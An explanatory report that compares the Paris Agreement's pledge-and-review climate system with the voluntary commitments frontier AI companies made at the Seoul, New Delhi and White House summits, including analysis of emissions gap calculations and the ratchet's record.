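# Pledge-and-review climate diplomacy as a model for voluntary AI commitments

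## How climate diplomacy and the AI summits came to rely on voluntary pledges

Under pledge and review, each party sets its own commitment and others examine the results in public, with no penalty for falling short. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement, the United Nations climate treaty under which almost every country writes a plan for its own greenhouse gas emissions, reports on it and renews it every five years. Thousands of companies have made their own climate pledges alongside the treaty. Since 2023, international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) have also relied on voluntary pledges, mostly from frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

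Suppose five housemates split their energy bill equally, and the bill is too high. Under pledge and review, each of them writes a promise on a sheet on the fridge, rather than all agreeing to cut their use by a fifth or pay extra. One will turn the radiator off at night, another will take shorter showers, and a third writes "try to be careful". Every month they read the meter and go through the sheet together, but nobody pays a fine for breaking a promise. The hope is that they will keep their promises to avoid looking lazy, and will promise more once they see the others keep theirs. But the promises come in different units, so nobody can easily tell whether they add up to a smaller bill, and the vaguest promise is the safest to make. Because they split the bill equally, each person also keeps only a fifth of what they save.

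Falkner (2016) similarly describes the Paris Agreement as a system in which countries make voluntary pledges that others can compare and review, in the hope that "naming and shaming" will raise ambition. Scholars call this bottom-up because each party sets its own commitments. In a top-down agreement, the parties negotiate their commitments together. Bodansky (2011), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, warns against confusing this choice with whether an agreement is legally binding. A treaty can oblige a country to write a plan but let it decide what the plan contains. Governments can also negotiate a common target that none of them is legally bound to meet.

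### From Japan's proposal to Kyoto

When climate change reached the diplomatic agenda in the late 1980s, negotiators already had a top-down model in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits how much of certain ozone-depleting chemicals each country may produce and consume. Western European governments wanted the same approach for greenhouse gases, with negotiated targets and dates, but the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted.

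Japan offered a compromise in Geneva in June 1991, a year before governments were due to sign a climate convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The UNFCCC's *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991) includes a Japanese paper on a "pledge and review process". According to an account reproduced in *June 23, 1991* (2025), a post on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays, the proposal was meant to bridge the gap between a White House that refused commitments and other industrialised countries that wanted binding ones. States would sign a convention with no commitments in it, pledge whatever targets they could, and review both the pledges and their implementation at agreed intervals.

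The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in 1992, combined elements from both camps. Its bottom-up part, Article 4.1, legally obliges all parties to develop national climate policies and report on them, which Bodansky calls a version of pledge and review. Its top-down part, Article 4.2, gave developed countries a common but non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

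At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties judged that aim inadequate and set pledges aside. They began talks on quantified targets for developed countries but left open whether the targets would be binding. In 1996, US negotiators gave in to European demands for binding targets. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*. Governments bargained over each number. European Union countries agreed to cut emissions by 8% and Japan by 6%, while Australia won the right to increase its emissions by 8%. The US delegation accepted a 7% cut, although it had arrived saying it would go no further than holding emissions level.

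That US target never took effect. In July 1997, about five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution. In *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, Biniaz reads the resolution as a signal of dissatisfaction with any agreement that bound developed countries without also committing developing countries in the same period. No president submitted the protocol to the Senate for ratification. According to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, President George W. Bush then backed away from the treaty, arguing that it would give countries such as China an unfair economic advantage.

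Kyoto entered into force in 2005 without the United States, and its coverage then shrank. *Evolution of the International Climate Effort* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2014) reports that the countries with first-round targets accounted for about a quarter of global emissions, and those that accepted second-round targets for 14%. Canada missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew.

Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, trace Kyoto's failure to three flaws in the process: its reliance on negotiated targets and timetables with little input from domestic politics, a consensus rule that let a few small states block a decision, and the exemption for developing countries, whose emissions were growing fast. The Senate's objection was to the exemption. Because Kyoto combined all three, its failure is weak evidence against any one of them alone, including binding targets.

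### The return of pledges at Copenhagen and Paris

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 did not produce the new treaty that many governments had expected to follow Kyoto. In the closing hours, the leaders of more than 25 countries negotiated a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. It let each developed country choose its own target, base year and accounting rules, and gave developing countries still more latitude. The leaders accepted the pledges countries had already announced without bargaining over them. A handful of states led by Sudan, Venezuela and Bolivia objected, and the full conference could agree only to "take note" of the accord. A year later, at Cancún, the parties brought its contents into the official UN process.

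Participation grew quickly, and more than 90 countries, including all the major economies, made quantified pledges. But Bodansky and Diringer found these hard to evaluate or compare, and the pledges together fell well short of what was needed to limit warming to 2°C. They concluded that neither Kyoto nor Copenhagen had produced an adequate response.

The standard case for negotiated targets is that no country gains much by cutting emissions alone, so each will act only if it is confident that others will, and a binding treaty provides that confidence. In 2011, Bodansky accepted this logic but thought it didn't explain well what governments were doing. The European Union was cutting emissions without waiting for other countries. The large developing countries seemed to prefer no deal to one with internationally negotiated limits on their own emissions. Hardly any government offered to do more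 in return for action by others, though the EU said it would raise its cut from 20% to 30% as part of a global deal. He concluded that most governments saw climate policy as domestic policy, since it affects energy, farming, transport and land use, and that pledges were a way to build trust until something stronger became possible. He conceded that the Copenhagen pledges were clearly inadequate, but questioned whether another treaty like the Kyoto Protocol would have done any better.

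The Paris Agreement of December 2015 kept the pledges and built a permanent cycle around them. Governments had decided two years earlier that each would submit its plan before the conference, in whatever form it liked. By mid-December 2015, Keohane and Oppenheimer report, 187 countries responsible for 95% of global emissions had done so. Under Kyoto a government risked embarrassment if it missed its target, while at Paris it risked embarrassment if it arrived without a plan. This is a good explanation of why nearly every government joined, and it also suggests that joining required little of them.

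The treaty does contain legal duties, mostly about procedure. In the UNFCCC text, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" a nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate plan it writes for itself, and must submit a new one every five years. Each NDC is meant to go beyond the one before, an expectation negotiators call the ratchet. The parties must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" what they have pledged, but Keohane and Oppenheimer point out that this does not legally bind them to carry the plans out.

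*The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the review process that accompanies the NDCs. Countries file a progress report every two years under common rules called the enhanced transparency framework. Independent experts check the reports for consistency and transparency, and governments then question one another about them in a format designed to avoid confrontation. Every five years, the global stocktake assesses the parties' collective progress. No body can punish a country that falls behind. The first stocktake ended in 2023, and the parties completed the first full cycle of stocktake, new pledges and progress reports in 2025, according to *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025) from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), a US nonprofit. Evidence on how the whole design performs is therefore recent and covers only one cycle.

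All Our Yesterdays takes the 1991 proposal as a sign that Paris was "always going to fail". The history supports that claim less than it might seem to, because governments tried the main alternative between 1991 and Paris, and the countries that accepted its targets never accounted for more than about a quarter of global emissions. The softer design has not kept every country in either. The United States, whose objections did much to shape it, announced its withdrawal in 2017, returned under President Biden and has since left again.

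### The AI summits

Climate negotiators returned to pledges after binding targets had failed, whereas the AI summits have used only pledges from the start. The strongest practical argument for the Paris design is that the important players had rejected binding targets. For AI, that is so far only an assumption, because governments at the summits have not negotiated a binding target that the leading AI powers then refused.

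The meetings are also much more modest than the climate conferences. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their purpose as an exchange on the opportunities and risks of AI. Each of the meetings listed below had a different host.

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and governments backed a scientific survey that became the International AI Safety Report.
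- Seoul, South Korea, May 2024: 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, here called the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.
- Paris, France, February 2025: about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.
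- New Delhi, India, February 2026: companies made a further set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.
- Geneva, Switzerland, June 2027: the Swiss government has offered the city as a centre of multilateral diplomacy and says that the financing is in place.
- United Arab Emirates, 2028: the Emirati government is to take over from Switzerland, and the two hosts plan to work together.

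### Countries and companies as pledgers

In climate policy, "pledge" can mean two things. Countries make nationally determined contributions (NDCs) under the Paris Agreement. Companies make net-zero pledges, which are promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions as far as possible by a set date and balance the rest with removals. They do so outside the treaty, because only states and the European Union can join it. In the decision that accompanied the agreement, governments welcomed the efforts of "non-Party stakeholders", including businesses, financial institutions and cities, and invited them to do more and to display their actions on a public web platform. Companies are not subject to the reporting duties, expert reviews or stocktake that apply to countries.

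The AI summits divide the work differently. Governments sign declarations about shared concerns and principles, while companies make the operational promises, such as to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to publish a safety framework. This framework is a policy that sets out which risks the company will test for, what level of risk is too high and what the company will do if a model reaches that level. Such promises have an effect only if the company's own employees change what they do.

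For that reason the corporate net-zero record is often the closer comparison, even though the Paris Agreement is far better known. A government deciding whether to keep an NDC considers voters, domestic lobbies and other governments, while a company deciding whether to keep a net-zero pledge or a safety framework considers its competitors, investors, customers and staff. Evidence about why companies keep or drop promises therefore comes from people in roughly the position of an AI executive, which is mostly not true of evidence about countries.

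Companies and states also differ in how far their promises can be enforced. Keohane and Oppenheimer start from the fact that no world government exists to make states keep their agreements, and much of the case for pledge and review depends on that fact. Companies, however, are subject to governments, and a legislature dissatisfied with a voluntary promise can make it a legal duty, at least for the companies in its jurisdiction. An argument that pledges are the best sovereign states can get from one another therefore does not settle what to do about companies.

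The country system is still the better guide to some questions, such as how to judge many pledges against one goal or how to keep a cycle going from one conference to the next. Governments built ways to do both around the NDCs, while net-zero pledges have no stocktake of their own under the treaty. The table compares the parts of the country system with what the AI summits have so far.

| Working part | Under the Paris Agreement | At the AI summits |
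| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge | NDCs, which countries renew every five years and the secretariat lists in a public registry | The Seoul and New Delhi commitments, and each company's own safety framework |
| Adding up | Analysts convert the pledges into total emissions and a projected temperature | None |
| Stocktake | The global stocktake, every five years | None; the International AI Safety Report surveys the science and does not measure collective progress on pledges |
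| Reporting | Progress reports every two years, under common rules | Whatever each company publishes, with no common format from the summits |
| Review | Independent experts check the reports, then governments question one another | None that is official; outside groups assess companies on their own initiative |
| Secretariat | The permanent UNFCCC secretariat in Bonn | None; the host changes with each summit |
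| Legal backing | A treaty duty to submit and report on NDCs, but none to achieve them | None for the summit commitments themselves |

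## What a pledge has to say

The legal force of an NDC depends largely on the verbs in Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*. "Shall" marks the legal duties, which require each party to submit an NDC, provide the information others need to understand it, and account for the results. Developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, which is only a recommendation. The verb is vaguer for the ratchet, under which each new NDC "will represent a progression" and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition".

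Article 4 leaves nearly everything else to the government that writes the plan. It sets no minimum emissions cut, no formula for a country's fair share and no compulsory type of target. The least developed countries and small island states may submit strategies and plans that reflect their special circumstances. On the simplest reading, a country meets its obligation by submitting any plan on time.

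### How far a country's discretion reaches

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, rejected that reading in a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Such opinions do not bind governments, but they carry weight as statements of what the law already requires. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, the United States and Kuwait had argued that nobody could review what a country puts in its NDC. The judges unanimously rejected this argument, and such unanimity is rare in the court's advisory opinions.

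The International Court of Justice found two binding duties in Article 4.2. The duty to prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC is an obligation of result, so a country that fails to submit one has breached the treaty. The duty to pursue domestic measures is an obligation of conduct, which requires a country to make its best efforts, using measures that are "reasonably capable" of achieving its NDC. A country therefore breaches this second duty if it does little to meet its target, but not merely because it misses the target.

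The judges treated "will" as setting requirements for an NDC's content. Each NDC must be more demanding than the one before, and each party "has to do its utmost" to make it as ambitious as possible. How much is expected of a country depends on its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. Together, the NDCs must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The judges reasoned partly from the treaty's structure, since its rules on explaining and accounting for NDCs would be meaningless if countries could pledge whatever they liked.

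The opinion still leaves governments a lot of room, because the 1.5°C test applies to the NDCs collectively and the judges gave no method for dividing the necessary cuts among countries. A government with a weak NDC can therefore argue that others should do more. The opinion is probably most useful against a government whose new NDC is weaker than its last or has no serious policies behind it.

### What a country must disclose

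Governments found it easier to agree on what a country must disclose about its pledge than on what it must promise. They adopted the disclosure rules in 2018 as Decision 4/CMA.1, the UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21*. The World Resources Institute's guide *Technical Details* describes these rules as much more detailed than the guidance that accompanied the treaty in 2015. The new rules apply from each country's second NDC onwards.

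The decision lists the information a country must provide for "clarity, transparency and understanding". The country gives a baseline, such as its emissions in a particular year, and a numerical target relative to that baseline. It states when the target period starts and ends, which sectors and gases the target covers, and the methods and assumptions behind the figures. It also describes how it prepared the plan, why it considers the plan fair and ambitious, and how the plan contributes to the treaty's goals.

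A second annex contains the accounting rules. Countries must use methods and metrics assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They must keep their definitions and data sources consistent between the pledge and later reports. Once a country has counted a category of emissions, it must try to keep counting it, and it must explain any category it leaves out. These rules make it harder for a government to meet a target by changing the baseline or dropping a sector.

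The main weakness is the phrase "as applicable", which qualifies the whole list. A country whose NDC is a set of policies may have no baseline figure to give, and can provide "other relevant information" instead. Governments also postponed until 2024 any discussion of further guidance on the "features" of NDCs, meaning the characteristics every pledge should have. C2ES (2024) still listed this as a matter for that year's conference. Governments are due to begin reviewing the disclosure rules in 2027, with a decision planned for 2028.

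### What companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments open with a list of general practices. In the text published by the UK government, companies agree to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The main part consists of eight commitments under three outcomes:

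- **Managing risk:** Companies will assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they will keep risks below them. They will also set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and keep improving their methods.
- **Accountability:** Companies will set up internal governance for these commitments and assign the necessary roles and resources.
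- **Transparency:** Companies will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or is commercially sensitive. They will also explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The strongest promise, under the first outcome, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the companies cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. ITPro quotes this promise and names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The text recommends input from home governments "as appropriate". Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) reports that companies had until the next summit, in Paris, to define their thresholds and publish a safety framework.

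A country writing an NDC has similar freedom, but the ICJ could draw limits from the words "progression" and "highest possible ambition". The Seoul text has no equivalent wording, so a company could replace a strict threshold with a looser one the following year without breaching it.

### What the New Delhi and White House texts added

Under the first of the New Delhi commitments of February 2026, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems (Fortune, 2026). The findings are meant to give policymakers evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*. Under the second, companies will test how well models work across languages and cultural contexts. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories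 as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language-testing requirement clear, though non-binding. Anyone can check whether a company has published a usage report or a set of language tests, which is easier than checking whether it has honored a promise to keep risk tolerable. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes that participants keep flexibility over tools and evaluation methods. Two companies could therefore both comply and publish results that nobody can compare.

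The White House accord of 2026 returned to safety. It has two names because, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains, the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while President Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four points, under which each company will:

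1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems;
2. empower an internal team to make sure these controls work and to fix any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended;
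4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the process and receive the reports.

The external audit and the board committee are more specific than anything in the Seoul text on accountability, but the four points include no risk threshold and no promise to withhold a model. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism.

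### What a common unit does

Climate analysts can compare very different pledges because most can be converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit weights each greenhouse gas by how much it warms the planet. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Suppose country A emitted 200 million tonnes in 2015 and pledges to cut its emissions by 40% by 2035. It will then emit 120 million tonnes. Country B emitted 100 million tonnes in 2015 and pledges to cut its emissions *per unit of GDP* by 40% over the same period, while expecting its economy to double. It will emit 100 × 2 × 0.6, or 120 million tonnes. Both governments can announce a 40% cut, but country B's emissions will rise by a fifth, and the two countries' combined emissions will fall by only 20%, from 300 million tonnes to 240 million. Once the pledges are in tonnes, anyone can add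 them up and compare the total with what the temperature goal requires.

AI safety pledges have no such unit. If one company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises an external audit of its cybersecurity controls, nobody can calculate which promise reduces risk more. This is partly because risk is harder to measure than emissions. A government can estimate much of its country's emissions by multiplying fuel consumption by a known factor. The risk from a model depends on what it can do, who uses it and how well the safeguards hold up, and the worst outcomes have not yet happened.

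Several partial substitutes for a tonne of emissions exist. The closest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because anyone can compare it across companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. But compute measures what went into a model, so two models with the same figure can differ greatly in their abilities and safeguards.

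The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are closer to what people worry about. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes them as levels of high-risk capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that the policies also set out when to run evaluations and when to halt development or deployment. If two companies ran the same test under the same conditions, they could compare their results, but at present each company can choose its own tests and decide what result is too high.

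Outsiders can also score the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did this for twelve companies and found their commitments too vague for readers to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. Such scores let readers compare the quality of policy documents, but a company with an excellent framework may still release a dangerous model if it ignores the framework or the framework misses the danger.

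### A Seoul promise in the form of an NDC

The table uses the main fields of Decision 4/CMA.1 to set out the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. The country is country A from the example above. The last column uses invented figures to show what a willing company could add on its own.

| Field in an NDC | Country A | The Seoul text | What a company could add |
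| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 200 million tonnes in 2015 | Empty | Novices with only a search engine complete 10% of a test on planning dangerous laboratory work |
| Numerical target | 40% lower, or 120 million tonnes | Empty; a threshold can be a description in words | No deployment if novices using the model complete more than 20% |
| Time frame | 2031 to 2035 | A deadline for the framework, but no period for the promise | 2027 to 2029 |
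| Scope | All sectors and gases | Severe risks from frontier models | Biological weapons, with reasons for leaving out other risks |
| Planning process | Consultation between ministries and the public | An explanation of how the company chose its thresholds | The executives responsible and the outside experts they consulted |
| Method | IPCC methods and metrics | No common method | The company's own test, published in enough detail to repeat |
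| Fairness and ambition | Reasons based on national income and past emissions | Empty | The company's own reasons, with no agreed principle to judge them by |
| Contribution to the common goal | How the target fits the 1.5°C goal | Empty | Empty |

A company could make its pledge much easier to check without waiting for a common unit of measurement. It would need to publish a test, a baseline and a limit, then report the results for each new model. Outsiders could then judge the company against its own pledge, though another company could choose an easier test or a higher limit.

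No single company can fill in the last field. Country A can relate its 120 million tonnes to a temperature goal that governments have agreed on. The companies that signed at Seoul have not agreed on a figure for acceptable risk across the industry, so nobody can work out whether a 20% limit is strict enough.

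## Adding up the pledges and raising them over time

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they noted "with concern" in the accompanying decision that the plans submitted so far would lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, too much for the 2°C goal. They went ahead partly because the treaty contained a procedure for raising the pledges later. A weak first pledge matters much less if a stronger one reliably follows, so the record of that procedure helps us judge whether modest AI commitments are a reasonable place to start.

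### How the ratchet is meant to work

The cycle has four steps and takes five years:

1. Each government submits an NDC with a target for a later year. The first plans arrived around 2015, many governments updated theirs in 2020 and 2021, and plans with targets for 2035 were due in February 2025.
2. Under the progression rule in Article 4.3, each new NDC is to go further than the last. A government may also strengthen an existing NDC at any time, but it doesn't have to.
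3. Under Article 14, the parties assess their collective progress in the global stocktake. The first ended in 2023 and the second is due in 2028.
4. Governments use the result when they write their next NDCs, which are due in 2030.

Country A from the earlier example emitted 200 million tonnes in 2015 and pledged a 40% cut by 2035. If its next NDC promises a 41% cut by 2040, the government can claim progression, although its emissions would fall by only 2 million tonnes in those five years. The International Court of Justice expects a government to do its utmost, so a 41% pledge might well breach the treaty as the judges read it. But no official body checks each new NDC against that standard before accepting it.

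The stocktake doesn't do this either, because it assesses only the parties' collective progress. It can show that the world needs deeper cuts, but not that any particular country should make them. Under Article 14, each government responds "in a nationally determined manner".

The 2025 pledges were the first that governments wrote after a stocktake, so they show how much of its result reached the national plans. In 2023, governments had agreed, among other things, to transition away from fossil fuels. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, note that only a third of the new plans submitted by the end of September 2025 expressed support for the transition.

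The 2028 stocktake may also be based on less scientific evidence. According to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, it is uncertain when the IPCC will finish its next report, and a delay would make it harder to judge progress against the latest evidence.

### How researchers calculate the two gaps

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the temperature goal every year in its Emissions Gap Report. As Tandon and Keating describe the 2025 edition, the researchers begin by estimating future emissions under three assumptions:

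- Countries follow only the policies they have already adopted.
- Countries also carry out their unconditional NDCs, which do not depend on outside help.
- Countries also carry out their conditional NDCs, which depend on support such as climate finance from richer countries.

The researchers then work out how high emissions could be in the same year on a pathway that holds warming to a chosen limit, usually with a 66% chance of success. Two subtractions give the gaps:

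Ambition gap = emissions if countries keep their pledges − emissions on the pathway

Implementation gap = emissions under current policies − emissions if countries keep their pledges

UNEP calls the ambition gap the "emissions gap." Its 2025 report estimated that in 2030 this gap would be 12 billion tonnes for unconditional pledges and a 2°C pathway, and the implementation gap would be 5 billion tonnes. So even if every government kept its unconditional pledge, more than two-thirds of the difference between emissions under current policies and the 2°C pathway would remain.

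To estimate warming from emissions, the researchers extend each scenario to 2100 and run it through a simple climate model called FaIR. The pledges stop in 2035, so the researchers generally assume that countries keep making a similar effort afterwards. Projected warming for 2100 therefore depends heavily on assumptions about decades for which most governments have made no detailed plan. The emissions gaps in tonnes need fewer assumptions and are a better measure of what governments have pledged.

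### The numbers in the 2026 report

Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of UNEP's summary. UNEP concluded that the world could no longer keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit, so it measured the pledges against a pathway with the "lowest possible" overshoot. On that pathway, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

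That pathway requires a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035, to about 32.1 billion tonnes. If countries fully implement their new NDCs, emissions will fall by 11 to 15%, to between 52.0 and 49.6 billion tonnes. That is at most a third of the necessary cut, and it leaves an ambition gap of 17.5 to 19.9 billion tonnes.

UNEP's own figure for the conditional pledges is 16 billion tonnes, which is 1.5 billion lower, and rounding alone cannot explain the difference. The reason may be that the 45% is a central value for pathways whose cuts range from 30 to 60%, and central values from different sets of models often do not subtract neatly. For a pathway that keeps warming below 2°C, UNEP puts the gap at 6 billion tonnes.

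The change of pathway also makes the gap look smaller. The 1.5°C pathway in the 2025 report assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020, which they had not. Measured against that pathway, the gap for the conditional pledges would have been 25 billion tonnes. Nine billion tonnes of that gap disappear because UNEP replaced an unreachable pathway with one that allows more warming. UNEP had good reason for the change, since a pathway that begins in the past is no use for planning. But anyone who compares the 2026 gap with older ones could mistake this reduction for progress, when it reflects a missed goal.

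The new pathway isn't easy either. Emissions would have to fall by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035. Harlan (2026) notes in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* that they fell by roughly that much in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy.

A second UN report in October 2026 seemed gloomier than UNEP's, but the two results are closer than the headlines suggest. In it, the UNFCCC secretariat examined 127 new NDCs from 154 parties (the European Union files one plan for itself and its 27 members). The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) reports that these plans would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% if countries also carry out the conditional parts. The secretariat measured from 2019 and UNEP from 2025. Emissions rose between those years, so the same pledge is a smaller cut when measured from 2019. The two reports also cover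 different sets of countries.

### Why the implementation gap shrank when the United States left

President Trump announced on his inauguration day in January 2025 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement for a second time. The treaty requires a year's notice, so the exit took effect in January 2026. The withdrawal removed the 2035 pledge that the Biden administration had submitted in 2024, and UNEP stopped counting it.

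The implementation gap was smaller in the 2026 report than before. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) attributes this largely to UNEP replacing the US pledge with a projection based on current US policies. With that change excluded, governments had made little overall progress in aligning their policies with their pledges.

The 2025 report estimated the effect of the US withdrawal in advance. While the US pledge counted, the difference between it and actual US policy was part of the world's implementation gap. After the withdrawal, the projection for the United States is the same in the pledge and current-policy scenarios, so the US adds nothing to the gap. The table shows the result for unconditional pledges and a 2°C pathway.

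| Gap in 2030, in billions of tonnes | With the US pledge | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambition gap | 12 | 14 |
| Implementation gap | 5 | 3 |
| Total distance from current policies to the pathway | 17 | 17 |

About 2 billion tonnes move from one gap to the other, and the total stays the same. Similarly, if a housemate in the earlier example takes her promise down from the fridge, she can no longer break it, but the energy bill is just as high. The implementation gap is therefore misleading on its own, because a country can narrow it either by carrying out its pledge or by abandoning it.

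A country can also keep the gap small by pledging very little. Mail & Guardian reports that only six members of the G20 group of large economies will probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. Tandon and Keating note that Russia and Türkiye are on course to cut emissions by more than they pledged, while Britain and Canada are likely to miss their targets. India can meet its target while its emissions rise, because the target measures emissions relative to the size of its economy. Ranking countries by whether they keep their promises would put Russia ahead of Britain, but that would reflect how demanding their targets are more than how strong their climate policies are.

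Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, corrects for easy targets. Where a country's target is weaker than what its current policies will deliver, the group uses the policies instead, so the country gets no credit for the target. The group can do this only because it can project the country's emissions independently of the pledge.

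### Whether later pledges were stronger

The Emissions Gap Reports give a rough record of the ratchet. Tandon and Keating cite UNEP's estimate that policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement would have led to warming of just below 4°C. The 2024 report was the last before most of the 2035 pledges arrived, so it shows roughly how much warming was expected after the 2020–21 round. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and Mail & Guardian gives those for 2026.

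| Source of the projection | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the time of Paris, 2015 | Just below 4°C | No comparable figure |
| 2024 report | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 report | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 report | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The column for current policies shows a large improvement since 2015, but the column for pledges is the better test of the ratchet's latest round. That column fell by 0.3°C in the 2025 report. UNEP said the new pledges had "barely moved the needle", attributing only 0.2°C of the fall to new pledges and policies and the other 0.1°C to changes in method. It also warned that the US withdrawal would soon cancel a further 0.1°C.

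The projection then rose by 0.3°C in 2026. Harlan reports that about half the increase came from removing the US pledge. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) quotes the report's other explanation, that researchers had revised their estimates of past emissions.

Excluding changes in method and data, the new pledges and policies lowered projected warming by about 0.2°C, and the US withdrawal raised it by about 0.15°C. The net improvement of about 0.05°C is smaller than the rounding in the published figures. These numbers are rough, and Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of the withdrawal lower, at 0.06 to 0.07°C. Even by that estimate, the withdrawal offset about a third of the round's reduction in projected warming.

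Climate Action Tracker's projections have changed little. If countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the group projects 2.6°C of warming, the same as a year earlier. If they also meet their long-term targets, it projects 2.1°C, down from 2.2°C. Its projection for current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C, mostly because of updated data. The group concludes that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". UNEP uses some of the group's data, so their results are not fully independent. But the five years include the entire first stocktake and the round of pledges that followed it, the only full cycle governments have gone through.

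Governments also submitted their plans late. Tandon and Keating report that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline, and that by September only 64 parties had submitted or announced a new NDC. The UNFCCC secretariat counted plans from 154 parties by the end of August 2026, so most governments eventually submitted one. Mail & Guardian lists only Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States as G20 members without a 2035 target.

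Late pledges weaken the ratchet because governments are supposed to see one another's pledges and respond. They also make the total unreliable. In 2025 the UN estimated that the pledges would cut emissions by 10% by 2035, but Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) explains that many plans had not arrived and the UN had to model them. The estimate fell to 6% once the actual plans had arrived and the US pledge was no longer counted.

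Hardly any government used its right to strengthen a pledge early. By September 2025, only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets. A year later, Mexico was the only G20 country that had strengthened its 2030 target. Most governments applied progression only to the next target year and left their 2030 targets unchanged, although cuts before 2030 would do most to limit the overshoot.

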